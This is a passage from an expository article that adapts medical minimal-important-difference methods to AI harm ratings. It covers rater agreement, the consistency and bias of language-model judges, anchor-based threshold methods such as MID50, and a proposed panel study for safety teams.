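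De Vet and colleagues also pointed out that half a standard deviation equals one SEM when the reliability is 0.75. At the invented reliability of 0.5, half a standard deviation is 0.60, which is smaller than the SEM of 0.85. It equals the smallest detectable difference between two scores only when the reliability is about 0.97. A developer who applied the half-standard-deviation rule to single-rater grades would therefore treat many gaps as meaningful that error alone could produce.

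Later medical studies give the rule partial support. Kawahara, Taira and colleagues (2022), in *Minimal important differences of EORTC QLQ-C30 for metastatic breast cancer patients*, compared distribution-based thresholds with MIDs based on patients' and clinicians' judgements. Most MIDs for changes within patients were between 0.3 and 0.5 standard deviations. On the overall quality-of-life scale, half a standard deviation was 11 points, and the MID was 9 points for improvement and 10 for deterioration. But most MIDs for differences between groups of patients were well below half a standard deviation. On the pain scale, half a standard deviation was 11.7 points, and the MID for improvement was 7.

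One SEM is no more dependable as a substitute. In the studies that de Vet and colleagues discuss, MIDs were close to one SEM for chronic lung and heart disease but 2.3 or 2.6 SEMs for back, neck and leg problems, partly because researchers had defined an important change differently. In *Meaningful differences and changes for five Patient‐Reported Outcomes Measurement Information System domains* (2025), Llave, Kim and colleagues studied 3,907 people with cancer. For depression, one SEM was 1.14 points, but the changes that matched patients' own reports of getting better or worse ranged from 2.0 to 4.4 points. Mouelhi and colleagues cite advice to use distribution-based results only as supporting evidence.

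Harm ratings add another difficulty because the developer chooses which responses to include. Suppose, for simplicity, that every response deserves either 0 or 4. If half of them deserve a 4, the standard deviation is 2.0 and the rule gives a threshold of 1.0. If 10% deserve a 4, the threshold is 0.6, and if 1% do, it is 0.2. Adding harmless responses to the dataset could therefore move a gap of 0.8 from below the threshold to above it, even though A and B had not changed. Patient samples vary too, but rarely as much as adversarial prompts differ from ordinary traffic.

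The standard error of measurement (SEM) is less sensitive than reliability to the mix of responses being rated. When the real differences between responses shrink, the standard deviation and the reliability both fall, and their effects on the SEM roughly cancel. The SEM can still change if the new mix contains responses that are easier or harder to grade.

### How well people agree about severity

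The invented reliability of 0.5 falls within a very wide range of published figures. In 2024, seven specialists in responsible AI graded the severity of 989 possible harms from AI products on a four-point scale, with three specialists grading each harm. Their average weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.09, near the bottom of the range. They graded short descriptions of what might go wrong, not actual responses, so they had to imagine most of the circumstances.

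Professional training doesn't guarantee better agreement. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three psychiatrists to grade 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health. They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which estimates the share of variation that comes from real differences between responses. For the severity of harm, it was 0.186 for one psychiatrist and 0.406 for the average of all three. The increase is what the standard formula for averages predicts:

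Reliability of k raters = kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

If the standard deviation were still 1.2, a reliability of 0.186 would mean that a gap of 0.8 needed 15 raters instead of nine.

Jafari and colleagues argue that averaging would not solve the problem, because the three psychiatrists disagreed for consistent reasons. Their average grades on some factors differed by as much as 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, one put safety first, another cared most about keeping the person engaged, and the third emphasised cultural context. They disagreed most about responses on suicide and self-harm, where errors could be fatal. Adding more psychiatrists would make the average more stable, and a developer could use it to estimate the profession's overall view. But the average might describe a response that no individual psychiatrist would endorse, and three people are too few to show how common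 each outlook is.

Agreement also varies with the type of harm. In *DisaBench*, alpha was 0.63 for the overall harmfulness of prompts and between 0.43 and 0.56 for more specific aspects of severity. When pairs of raters labelled the models' responses as harmful or safe, their average kappa was 0.31, and they disagreed on 27% of responses. Agreement was close to chance for responses that expressed pity (0.09) and highest for physical harm and stereotyping. A single SEM for all categories would be too large for some and too small for others.

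Ford and colleagues found that alpha on their five-level harm scale ranged from 0.28 to 0.94, depending on which model had written the responses. Alpha can be low even when raters usually give the same grade. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, exact agreement was 71% and alpha was 0.36, whereas for Pixtral 12B, exact agreement was 46% and alpha was 0.69. Most of Claude's responses were harmless, so they varied little in actual harm, and many grades would have matched by chance. Gwet's AC2, a coefficient designed for lopsided data, reverses the order, with 0.96 for Claude and 0.77 for Pixtral.

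The mix of harmless and harmful responses cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o also produced few harmful responses and had the highest alpha. Ford and colleagues suggest that its responses were easier to interpret. The method of calculation may also matter. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), which appears to cover the first phase of the same project, gives an alpha of 0.53 for Claude Sonnet 3.5, while the later paper gives 0.28. Alpha across all four models in the first phase was 0.80, higher than for three of the four individually. This is probably because combining safer and less safe models increases the spread of ratings.

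When Ford's annotators disagreed, they were usually one step apart, most often between "not at all harmful" and "mildly harmful". One-step disagreements are less serious than larger ones, but they are still bigger than a gap of 0.8.

In *Code Red!* (2025), three of the researchers reached much higher agreement, with an alpha of 0.95, when they labelled 1,000 responses to harmful programming requests. At that reliability, with a standard deviation of 1.2, one rater would be enough to detect a gap of 0.8. The three had first discussed the labels, extended the definitions and selected examples. Their task was also easier in one respect, because the labels separated refusals, warnings and full answers, which a rater can recognise without predicting what a user would do next. Clearer definitions can probably reduce careless errors, but they may do less to settle disagreements like those between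 the psychiatrists.

### Repeated grades from a language model

A developer might replace nine raters with nine runs of one language model, which would be much cheaper. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, measured how much such runs vary. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, used a 1-to-10 scale to score pairs of answers to 29 general tasks, fifty times each. The reliability of a single score was 0.575 for one model and 0.774 for the other. Nearly all the answers were good, with average scores above 9, and the narrow spread in scores probably lowered these figures, as it did for Claude's harm ratings.

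When the models had to pick the better answer, an average of 13.6% of runs went against the majority. A majority vote needed 11 runs to match the verdict of all fifty runs with 95% probability. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most consistent model gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of cases on MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality.

A benchmark's average safety score can stay the same while individual grades move up and down, and a reward model learns from the individual grades. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026) repeated its safety scoring three times on identical outputs and found that the average scores for most models hardly changed, but this doesn't show whether the individual grades were stable. *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026) reports the stability of both averaged and individual scores for exam answers. The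 most stable model's averaged scores had a reliability of 0.992, but two runs gave exactly the same score only 72% of the time. Most of those differences must have been small, since the average difference was 0.1 points.

A harder test is to change the wording but keep the meaning. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, had six models judge the same responses in English and in five machine translations. When the models judged whether a response was safe, alpha between a model's verdicts in different languages ranged from 0.09 to 0.80. The model with an alpha of 0.09 gave almost every response the same label, so its verdicts still matched 98.7% of the time. Agreement was generally better for violence and other overt harms than for advice in regulated fields such as finance. The translations may also have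 caused some of the inconsistency.

Even perfect repeatability would not show that the grades were correct. A model that always preferred the first of two responses would give the same verdict every time. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) found a milder form of this bias among 21 models. Two of them, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had test-retest reliability above 0.95, but their choices depended substantially on the order of the responses. Qwen chose the response in one position about 69% of the time, compared with the 50% expected of an unbiased model. Developers can reduce this bias by presenting each pair in both orders, but other biases have no such simple remedy.

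Two ratings can differ because one rater is stricter than the other. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay marking, the average scores of different models were 15–33% of the scale apart, compared with 0.7–1.0% for pairs of trained human markers. On a harm scale from 0 to 4, a difference of 15–33% would be 0.6 to 1.3 points, which could produce a gap of 0.8 between two responses if different models graded them. Rank correlations with human scores do not detect differences in strictness, because raising or lowering all of a model's grades by the same amount does not change their order.

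Repeated runs of one model are an extreme case of raters with a shared bias. Averaging them removes the variation between runs but not the bias. If the model gives the same grade every time, the SEM and the smallest detectable difference calculated from its repeats are both zero, so every gap looks real. To account for the bias, the developer has to compare the model's grades with someone else's. *MHSafeEval* (2026) did this for 100 mental health dialogues, using a model's severity scores to separate harmful responses from safe ones. The model matched expert judgements 78–87% of the time, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39. It flagged more than 91% of the responses that the experts considered harmful, which implies that much of the disagreement was over responses they considered safe.

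Using several models helps only to the extent that their errors differ. Atil, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?*, had pairs of students rank three small models' answers to 984 prompts by harmfulness, then gave the same task to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the large models' rankings scored 0.70 to 0.79 against each other but only 0.53 to 0.60 against the students'. Some of that difference may reflect the students' own errors. On 85 prompts that two experts also ranked, Claude's rankings were as similar to the students' as the experts' were.

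The large models also judged fewer answers harmful than the students did, but the models Sachdeva and Boudol tested on hate speech were stricter than the median human rater. A developer therefore can't apply a standard correction to model grades. Estimating the size and direction of the bias requires some human grades for the same kind of responses.

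## Finding the smallest important difference with an outside judgement

A developer cannot tell from ratings alone whether a gap of 0.8 matters. They also need an anchor, an outside judgement or outcome whose meaning is already clear. In medicine, the anchor is usually the patients' own rating of how much they have changed, from "much worse" to "much better". Between 1989 and 2018, more than 500 studies used anchors to produce over 5,000 minimal important differences (MIDs), according to Vach and Saxer (2024) in *Anchor-based minimal important difference values are often sensitive*.

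Anvari and Lakens brought the method into psychology. They used people's reports of feeling different to interpret changes on a scale of positive and negative emotions. The worked example in this section uses invented figures because there is no published MID for a harm scale.

### Choosing an anchor

An anchor for harm ratings should be independent of the ratings and relevant to the decision that the MID will inform. It also shouldn't repeat the definitions of the scale it is meant to interpret, because that would make the comparison circular.

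A developer could show a panel two responses, A and B, and ask whether B is meaningfully more harmful than A. This question is directly about importance. A close precedent in medicine is the vignette method, which Terwee, Peipert and colleagues (2021) describe in *Minimal important change (MIC)*. Patients read descriptions of hypothetical patients and say whether moving from one state to another would be an important change. They don't have to remember an earlier condition, and researchers don't have to wait for a follow-up.

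The panel's answers are independent only if its members have not graded the same responses. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), reviewers saw two responses side by side and gave each a safety score from 0 to 3. If a developer added a question to a task like this about whether the difference in harm was meaningful, reviewers would probably answer in line with the scores they had just given. A separate panel avoids that problem, but it may miss the same hidden dangers as the raters.

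Alternatively, the developer could ask experts whether the difference would change what they would do, such as adding a warning or withholding the response. This is closer to the original medical definition, which also referred to a change in treatment. But the answer depends on the action's downsides, so experts might want a larger gap before withholding a response than before adding a warning. Experts may also disagree with the people affected. *An overview of using qualitative techniques to explore and define estimates of clinically important change* describes a study in which experts and people with multiple sclerosis set severity thresholds from vignettes. The two groups agreed on leg function and sleep, but patients set higher thresholds for the more severe levels of arm problems and fatigue.

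A written policy takes less work to use, because it already separates permitted responses from prohibited ones. The developer could call a gap important if only one of the two responses breaks the policy. But the policy sets a threshold for harm rather than for the difference between responses, so two almost identical responses can fall on opposite sides of it, and two very different ones can both be prohibited.

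Policy anchors can also be circular. Ji and colleagues already separate minor from moderate harm by the need for outside help, so an anchor based on whether professionals would have to intervene would only reproduce that boundary. Similarly, *Safe for Whom?* (2025) uses a seven-point severity scale with job loss and major debt at level 5 and bankruptcy and serious injury at level 6, so an anchor based on bankruptcy would mostly test whether raters had followed the instructions.

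Observed consequences would be the most convincing anchor. Zhang, Xi and Huang (2023) reviewed 340 medical studies in *The anchor design of anchor-based method to determine the minimal clinically important difference* and recommended objective anchors as the first choice, because patients' memories can bias subjective ones. Only 20 of the studies used an objective anchor. AI developers would find objective anchors even harder to use, since they rarely learn what a user did with a response, and the same response may injure one person and have no effect on another. Reports of actual harm could help check an MID, but they probably wouldn't supply the hundreds of comparable pairs needed to estimate one.

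Another language model could judge any number of pairs, but its answers may depend on the wording of the question. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) compared 12 prompts for the same judge model. The judge labelled between 13.3% and 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's responses harmful, depending on the prompt. Across six target models, rewording a prompt without changing its structure or framing changed the harmful rate by an average of 10.8 percentage points. An MID anchored to such a judge would partly reflect the choice of prompt.

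A separate human panel is therefore the most practical main anchor for harm ratings, and expert decisions can serve as a second. Zhang and colleagues also recommend using several anchors, because different anchors can produce different MIDs.

### Judging whether an estimate is credible

In *Evaluating the credibility of anchor based estimates of minimal important differences*, Devji, Carrasco-Labra and colleagues (2020) developed a set of questions for judging anchor-based MIDs. The table gives their five core questions, each with a possible equivalent for harm ratings.

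| Question about a medical MID | Equivalent for harm ratings |
|---|---|
| Does the patient, or a necessary proxy, answer both the questionnaire and the anchor? | Do the chosen judges answer the anchor question themselves? |
| Is the anchor easy to understand and relevant? | Do panel members understand "meaningfully more harmful" in the same way? |
| Does the anchor correlate well with the questionnaire? | Do panel members call larger gaps meaningful more often? |
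| Is the MID precise? | Is its confidence interval narrow compared with one step on the scale? |
| Does the anchor's threshold represent a small but important difference? | Does it separate "not enough to matter" from "just enough to matter"? |

Four further questions apply to anchors that ask patients how much they have changed. One is about the time between assessments, because patients may forget how they felt. Memory is less of a concern for panel members, who can read both responses together. The other three check whether the anchor reflects the change rather than mainly the patient's present state. A panel could make a similar mistake if its members judged only the response they read last.

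The first core question is the hardest to adapt, because harm raters are usually not the people harmed. Skin disease is a closer comparison, since doctors often grade its severity. *The Meaning and Reliability of Minimal Important Differences (MIDs) for Clinician-Reported Outcome Measures* applied the questions to 29 MIDs for scales that doctors use to grade skin disease. Patients or their proxies answered the anchor for 13 of the MIDs, and doctors or investigators answered it for 16. For 17 of the 29, the original researchers reported no correlation between the anchor and the scale.

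The evidence behind many medical MIDs is weak. In a systematic review of questionnaires about female urinary incontinence, Barbosa-Silva, Calixtre and colleagues (2024) found 78 anchor-based estimates and rated them all low in credibility. Patients had answered both the questionnaire and the anchor in every case, and the anchor was understandable in 75. But 61 estimates were not precise enough, 42 used an anchor threshold that did not represent a small but important difference, and 24 came from studies that did not report the anchor's correlation with the questionnaire. On one questionnaire scored from 0 to 21, MIDs ranged from 1.6 to 4.7 points when the anchor was slight improvement, and from 3.4 to 5.7 when it was strong improvement.

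Barbosa-Silva and colleagues used a strict rule, under which one unfavourable answer was enough for a low rating. Devji and colleagues had not specified how to combine the answers. In a review of questionnaires for arm injuries, van Bruggen, Opperman and colleagues (2026) required favourable answers to only three of the five core questions. Eight of the 11 studies passed, but none had favourable answers to all five. A "low credibility" rating therefore depends partly on the reviewers' rule, but missing correlations and imprecise estimates are problems under any rule.

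Researchers also disagree about how strong the correlation should be. Terwee and colleagues recommend at least 0.30, and Llave and colleagues required 0.37. In a study of a thyroid cancer questionnaire, Singer, Sykiotis and colleagues (2026) required 0.70 for differences between groups of patients. None of their anchors came close, so they reported no MID for those differences. For changes within patients, they treated only correlations below about 0.15 as poor.

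Singer and colleagues' results show that a weak anchor can make an estimate very imprecise. For worsening voice problems, the correlation was 0.48 and the smallest important change was 13 points on a 100-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 22. For improvement in temperature tolerance, the correlation was 0.03 and the confidence interval ran from −463 to 342, although the estimate itself, 11 points, looks just as plausible.

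### Turning judgements into a threshold

The oldest calculations compare average scores. Applied to harm ratings, the mean change method would take all the pairs in which the panel called B "a little more harmful" and use their average severity gap as the MID. The mean difference method also subtracts the average gap among pairs that the panel called "about the same":

MID = average gap ("a little more harmful") − average gap ("about the same")

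If those averages were 0.9 and 0.2, the mean change method would give 0.9 and the mean difference method 0.7. Terwee and colleagues object that the mean change is the average of a group, not the threshold for entering it. Some pairs where the panel considered one item a little more harmful than the other must have had gaps below 0.9.

Other methods look for a threshold directly. They divide the pairs into those that the panel judged meaningfully different and those that it did not, then ask how well the gap predicts the judgement. In an invented dataset, the panel judges B meaningfully worse than A in 30% of pairs. The gap is B's harm rating minus A's, so it can be negative. Its standard deviation is 0.9, and its correlation with the panel's judgement is 0.6. A logistic regression gives the probability π that a panel member calls a gap of size g meaningful:

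ln [π(g) / (1 − π(g))] = −2 + 2.5g

According to this curve, 12% of judgements would be "meaningfully worse" when the two ratings are equal, 62% when the gap is 1, and 95% when it is 2. The 12% may reflect rating errors, panel errors, or harm the ratings do not capture.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) method, named after a curve used to evaluate diagnostic tests, treats the gap in ratings as a test for a meaningful difference. Sensitivity is the share of meaningful pairs with a gap above the cut-off, and specificity is the share of other pairs with a gap below it. A common rule is to pick the cut-off that maximises their sum. If the gaps in the invented dataset follow a normal distribution, this cut-off is about 0.46, with a sensitivity of roughly 81% and a specificity of 79%.

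The predictive method arrives at the same point through the regression. It finds the gap that is equally likely among meaningful pairs and other pairs, so that knowing the gap does not change the initial 30% probability:

Predictive MID = [ln(p / (1 − p)) − a] / b = [ln(0.3 / 0.7) + 2] / 2.5 ≈ 0.46

Here p is the share of pairs judged meaningful, a is the regression's intercept and b is its slope. The ROC and predictive methods give the same result in very large samples if the regression fits, but Terwee and colleagues prefer the predictive method because its estimates are more precise.

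Both methods give biased results when the share of meaningful pairs is far from 50%. Terluin and colleagues used simulations to develop a correction, which Singer and colleagues applied when fewer than 40% of patients had changed:

Adjusted MID = predictive MID − (0.09 + 0.103r) × SD × ln(p / (1 − p))

In this formula, r is the correlation between the gap and the judgement, and SD is the standard deviation of the gaps. The invented figures give 0.46 + 0.12 = 0.58.

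MID50 is simpler. It is the gap at which half of the judgements are "meaningfully worse". The log-odds are zero at that point, so:

MID50 = −a / b = 2 / 2.5 = 0.80

### Why the answers differ

The same judgements have produced thresholds of 0.46, 0.58 and 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 4. Depending on which threshold a developer uses, the gap between Responses A and B could be well above it or only just above it.

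The disagreement arises mainly because only 30% of the pairs in the dataset were judged meaningfully different. At a gap of 0.46, a pair is as likely to be judged meaningful as the average pair, so seven in ten judgements would be that the difference did not matter. The predictive method is reasonable for sorting this particular set of pairs into two groups, but 0.46 is hard to describe as the smallest difference that a typical judge considers important.

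MID50 fits that description better. If each judge has a personal threshold unrelated to the gaps they happen to see, half of the thresholds are below MID50 and half are above it. The adjusted method is meant to estimate the average threshold, which equals the median if the thresholds are spread symmetrically. In the invented dataset, however, its correction covers only about a third of the distance from 0.46 to 0.80.

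The 50% threshold is still a convention. A developer especially worried about overlooking harm could choose the gap at which 30% of judgements are "meaningfully worse", which would be 0.46, provided that they chose the figure for that reason and not because of the mix of pairs.

Vach and Saxer suggest using the whole curve to interpret a difference, because a single threshold doesn't show how quickly opinion changes around it. With the invented curve, a gap of 1.6, twice MID50, would matter in 88% of judgements. With half the slope and the same MID50, it would matter in 73%.

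### When the model generating the responses changes

An MID should depend on the judges' views, not on which pairs a study happened to include. Vach and Saxer tested whether six methods meet this requirement. In their simulation, they kept the relationship between score changes and patients' judgements the same, with half of the patients reporting an improvement at a change of about 2.5 points. They varied only the distribution of the score changes, using averages of 0, 2, 4 and 6 points and several standard deviations. For each of 16 distributions, they simulated 1,000 studies of 123 patients.

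Only MID50 stayed at about 2.5 throughout. When the standard deviation was 2 and the average change rose from 0 to 6, the ROC and predictive thresholds rose from less than 1 to more than 5. The adjusted method gave results from about 1 to 4.5, and the mean change method from 0 to 4. The mean difference method gave results between 1 and 4, which depended more on the standard deviation than on the average. Mean change, ROC and mean difference account for 89% of published MIDs for changes in score, so this sensitivity may partly explain why estimates for the same questionnaire vary so much.

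MID50 is stable because it uses only the curve π, which describes how people judge a change of a given size. A study with more large changes has more data at the upper end of the curve, but the curve stays the same. The predictive method also uses the overall share of positive judgements, which rises when large changes are more common.

The same thing would happen to a developer whose model became safer. Suppose the average gap between pairs is 1.4 for an early model and 0.2 for a later one. The panel's standards do not change, so the invented curve applies to both models.

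| Average gap | Pairs judged meaningful | Predictive MID | Adjusted MID | MID50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 70% | 1.14 | 1.02 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 | 50% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.2 | 30% | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.80 |

The predictive method would lead the developer to conclude that the smallest important difference had fallen by more than half. A gap of 0.8 would be too small to matter for the early model but large enough for the later one, even though the panel would judge it the same way both times.

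A stable threshold can still be wrong. Vach and Saxer point out that always setting the MID at 10 would also be perfectly stable. They present MID50 as proof that a stable method exists, and want its accuracy tested further before anyone recommends it.

MID50 also loses its stability if the gaps contain a lot of rater error. The panel reacts to the responses themselves, not to the raters' noisy grades, and an unusually large measured gap tends to overstate the real one. If real gaps and rater errors both follow normal distributions, and half of the panel consider a real gap of T important, then:

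Measured MID50 = average gap + (T − average gap) / reliability of the gaps

This example uses the invented rater error from the previous section and a standard deviation of 0.9 for the measured gaps. With five raters per response, the reliability of the gaps is about 0.64. If T is 0.8, the measured MID50 is then 0.47 when the average gap is 1.4, and 1.13 when it is 0.2. With 20 raters per response, the reliability is about 0.91 and the two values are much closer, at 0.74 and 0.86. A developer who wants to reuse an MID50 for a new model therefore needs precise ratings in the original study, even if the training data has only a few raters per response.

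### Measures with a single question

Most harm ratings are the answer to a single question. Terluin, Pua and colleagues (2026) deal with measures of this kind in *Estimating the minimal important change of single-item measures*. They begin with a newer version of the adjusted method, which takes account of the reliability of the anchor judgements:

Adjusted MID = predictive MID − (0.8 / R − 0.5) × SD × r × ln(p / (1 − p))

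If the anchor's reliability, R, is 0.65, the formula gives an MID of 0.80 for the invented dataset, the same as MID50. But the MID is 0.69 if R is 0.8 and 0.96 if R is 0.5, so a developer needs a good estimate of R to use this formula.

Researchers usually get that estimate from factor analysis, which infers a hidden quantity from several related measurements. It requires at least three measurements for each hidden quantity, but a single-question measure supplies only two, the score itself and the anchor. Terluin and colleagues solve this by adding an auxiliary measure that overlaps with the quantity of interest but need not match it exactly. Factor analysis can then estimate the anchor's reliability for the adjusted method, or estimate the MID directly.

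They tested both approaches on 15,552 simulated datasets, each with 2,000 people and a true MID of 0.8. Both were close to the true value on average, at 0.79 to 0.80 for the adjusted method and 0.80 for the direct method. The typical error of a single estimate was 0.07 for the direct method and 0.15 to 0.17 for the adjusted method. The adjusted method did worst when very many or very few people had improved and people's judgements of change depended heavily on how they felt at the time.

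The researchers also analysed pain ratings from 411 people who had knee replacements. On a 100-point scale, the direct method gave an MID of 17 and the adjusted method gave 21. Because nearly everyone had improved at least a little, the researchers had to set the anchor's threshold at "much improved", so both figures may be larger than a minimal difference. The direct method's model also often failed to reach a solution in a sample of this size. When the researchers resampled the data to calculate confidence intervals, it failed in 36% of the samples with one auxiliary measure and 59% with another.

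Terluin and colleagues see no further use for the mean change, ROC, predictive and older adjusted methods for finding the average person's threshold. The invented dataset supports their criticism of the predictive and older adjusted methods, which gave results well below 0.80.

For harm ratings, an auxiliary measure would have to describe each response in the pair. *SciHazard* (2026), a benchmark of scientific safety risks, has two candidates. It scores each response from 1 to 4 on both executability (how complete its instructions are) and net-new risk (how much dangerous knowledge it adds). Its overall score also includes the severity of the hazard in the user's query, but severity cannot show which of two responses to the same prompt is worse, because it is the same for both. Executability would suit questions about dangerous experiments much better than insults or bad medical advice, so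 a developer would probably need different auxiliary measures for different kinds of harm.

### Estimating the threshold on hidden severity

Bjorner, Terluin and colleagues (2022) took another approach in *Establishing thresholds for meaningful within-individual change using longitudinal item response theory*. Item response theory, the family that includes the Rasch model, treats each answer as an imperfect sign of a hidden quantity, such as a patient's health. Bjorner and colleagues added the anchor question to such a model:

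ln [P(meaningful) / P(not meaningful)] = α(d − β)

Here d is the change in the hidden quantity, α describes how closely the anchor follows that change, and β is the threshold, the value of d at which the probability is 50%. This is the MID50 rule applied to the hidden change instead of the observed scores, so the model can allow for errors in both the scores and the anchor.

The researchers tested the model on simulated answers from 2,000 people to a 12-question survey at three follow-ups. The share of people reporting an improvement rose from 34.5% to 51.1% and then 72.0%, while the true threshold stayed at 0.5 on the hidden scale. The model's estimates were 0.56, 0.50 and 0.46. In survey points, they were all between 3 and 4, whereas the traditional methods gave results from about 2 to 10. All the methods roughly agreed when about half the people had improved, although the researchers did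 not trust the mean change result at that follow-up.

Bjorner and colleagues think that errors in the anchor are the most likely explanation. When few people have really improved, many of those who report an improvement are mistaken, and their small score changes lower the traditional estimates. When most people have improved, the errors raise the estimates. A panel that looked at mostly trivial differences between responses could produce an artificially low MID in the same way.

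If the same five people graded every response, a developer could treat their grades like the answers to a five-question survey. A statistical model fitted to the grades would estimate the severity at which each rater moves from one grade to the next, the hidden severity of each response, and the difference in severity at which half of the panel considered one response meaningfully worse than the other. The developer would not have to assume that all steps on the scale are equal. The raters and the panel would still need to have the same kind of harm in mind, and the adaptation needs testing on real harm ratings.

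To express the result as a gap in grades, the developer could follow Bjorner and colleagues' procedure and simulate many pairs of responses whose hidden severities differ by β, then take the median gap between their grades. If the steps on the scale are unequal, the median gap may depend on how severe the milder response is.

### A study that a safety team could run

A safety team could estimate an MID for its own scale with about 400 pairs of responses, each pair answering the same prompt. The pairs should range from almost no difference to a large one. Terwee and colleagues recommend at least 100 patients, with about half reporting an important change, and van Bruggen and colleagues recommend at least 50 in each group. With the invented curve and one judgement per pair, the 95% confidence interval for MID50 would be roughly 0.6 to 1.0 for 100 pairs and 0.7 to 0.9 for 400 pairs.

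The team can use existing harm ratings to find a suitable mix of pairs, but it should collect new ratings for the analysis, because some pairs chosen for their large gaps will have had them only by chance. Twenty raters could grade each response from 0 to 4, without seeing the other response in the pair. This would take 16,000 grades, about a fifth as many as Ford and colleagues collected for their study of eight models.

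A separate panel would then read both responses in random order, without seeing the grades. Its members should include people with experience of the kinds of harm in the study. The team could ask them how the second response compares with the first, with these options:

- not more harmful
- more harmful, but not enough to matter
- more harmful, and just enough to matter
- much more harmful

The threshold for the MID lies between the second and third options. These need to be separate because a panel member may notice a difference without considering it important. The team should test the wording on a few people first. In *Deciding on thresholds for clinical relevance of PROMIS-upper extremity v2.0*, the researchers replaced an unclear question about swinging a tennis racket after feedback from an expert group, before showing their vignettes to patients.

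With five judgements per pair, the team could measure how much the panel disagrees and estimate how reliable the anchor is. A smaller group of experts could also judge whether the difference would change which action they would choose. The team should report that result separately, since averaging it with the panel's MID would mix a judgement about harm with a judgement about the downsides of acting.

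For the main analysis, the team would fit the logistic curve, check it against the actual share of "enough to matter" judgements at each gap size, and calculate MID50. It could then estimate a confidence interval by repeating the calculation on thousands of random resamples of the data. Each resample should keep all the judgements about a prompt together, because they are not independent. The item response model would be a useful second analysis, especially if the ratings were less reliable than expected.

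The team should collect responses from at least two models and fit a separate curve for each. If the MID50s differ by more than chance would explain, the cause may be rater error or a difference in the kinds of harm the models produce. In that case, the team should not apply either figure to a third model without rechecking it.

The team should also decide in advance when it will report no MID. It could reasonably withhold one if the correlation between the gap and the panel's judgement is below 0.30, or if the confidence interval is wider than one step on the scale.

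## Why a single threshold may not fit every case

The MID50 of 0.80 in the invented dataset is a single figure for all prompts, judges and levels of harm. Medical researchers have often found several MIDs for the same questionnaire, depending on how ill patients were at the start, whether they got better or worse, and who judged the change. If the MID for harm ratings varies in the same way, a threshold of 0.80 will be too high for some pairs of responses and too low for others.

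### Starting severity

In the studies of low back pain that de Vet and colleagues summarise, patients with severe disability had to improve by more points than patients with mild disability before they considered the change important. In a study of obesity, the MID was about equal to one SEM for people with moderate starting scores, considerably larger for people with high scores, and much smaller for people with low scores.

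The way researchers look for this pattern may create part of it. They usually sort patients by their first score and calculate an MID for each group. *Assessing baseline dependency of anchor-based minimal important change (MIC)* (Terluin, Roos and colleagues, 2021) tested this practice on 100,000 simulated patients whose threshold for improvement averaged 7.5 points, regardless of how healthy they were at the start. When the researchers split the patients at the median first score, the adjusted method gave an MID of 8.9 for the less healthy half and 6.3 for the healthier half. Some patients were in the less healthy half only because measurement error had lowered their first score. Their second score tended to be higher even if their health hadn't changed, which inflated that half's measured improvement and its MID.

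The solution is to sort patients by a separate measurement that plays no part in the change score. Terluin and colleagues compared the two approaches in 614 people who had knee surgery. With the usual method, the MID appeared to depend on the starting score for all five scales of a questionnaire. With separate measurements, this was still true for pain, symptoms, daily activities and sport, but not for quality of life. The back pain studies predate this warning and may exaggerate the effect. The obesity study at least adjusted for regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme scores to be less extreme the next time. *Revisiting minimally important changes for the Oxford Hip and Knee scores* still groups changes by the patient's first score.

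A safety team would make the same mistake if it sorted pairs by Response A's harm rating and then used that rating to calculate the gap. Suppose each response has five raters with the invented rater error from earlier, real gaps average 0.8 at every level of severity, and the panel's threshold is always 0.8. The measured MID50 would be about 0.95 where A's rating was one standard deviation below average and about 0.65 where it was one standard deviation above. The team would conclude that judges are more sensitive to differences between severe responses, even though rater error caused the whole effect.

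This is easier to avoid with text than with patients, because a response stays the same from one rating to the next. If twenty people rate each response, the team can use ten of the ratings to sort the pairs and the other ten to calculate the gaps.

It is hard to predict what a properly designed study would find. The back pain results suggest that judges would need a larger gap between two severe responses than between two mild ones to consider the difference important. But if harm grows roughly exponentially with severity, as it did in the survey by Jiang and colleagues, half a step near the top of the scale represents far more harm than half a step near the bottom, so a panel might consider a smaller gap important between severe responses.

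The MID could also change abruptly at a particular point, such as the line between legal and illegal help. Suppose one pair of answers is rated 0.2 and 0.7 because the second answer is curt and slightly out of date. Another pair, about recovering a debt, is rated 1.3 and 1.8 because the second answer recommends impersonating a police officer. Both gaps are 0.5, so neither would count as meaningful under a single MID of 0.8, but many people would probably consider only the first trivial.

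The team can test this by adding a term to the logistic curve. In this invented example, L is 1 if only the more harmful response helps with something illegal, and 0 otherwise:

ln [π / (1 − π)] = −2 + 2.5g + 1.25L

The MID50 is 0.8 for ordinary pairs and 0.3 for pairs with one legal and one illegal suggestion. A gap of 0.5 would matter in 32% of judgements about ordinary pairs and 62% of judgements about legal-illegal pairs. The panel's answers determine how much legality matters, so the developer doesn't have to assume that every illegal suggestion is worse than every legal one. With 200 pairs of each kind and one judgement per pair, the two MID50s would have to differ by about 0.2 for the difference to be distinguishable from chance.

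### Direction of change and choice of judge

Some studies have found the same minimal important difference for improvement and deterioration, but others have not. De Vet and colleagues describe a study in which cancer patients who said they had got worse showed considerably larger score changes than those who reported a comparable improvement. On the SF-36, a general health questionnaire, people also needed a larger change to feel worse than to feel better.

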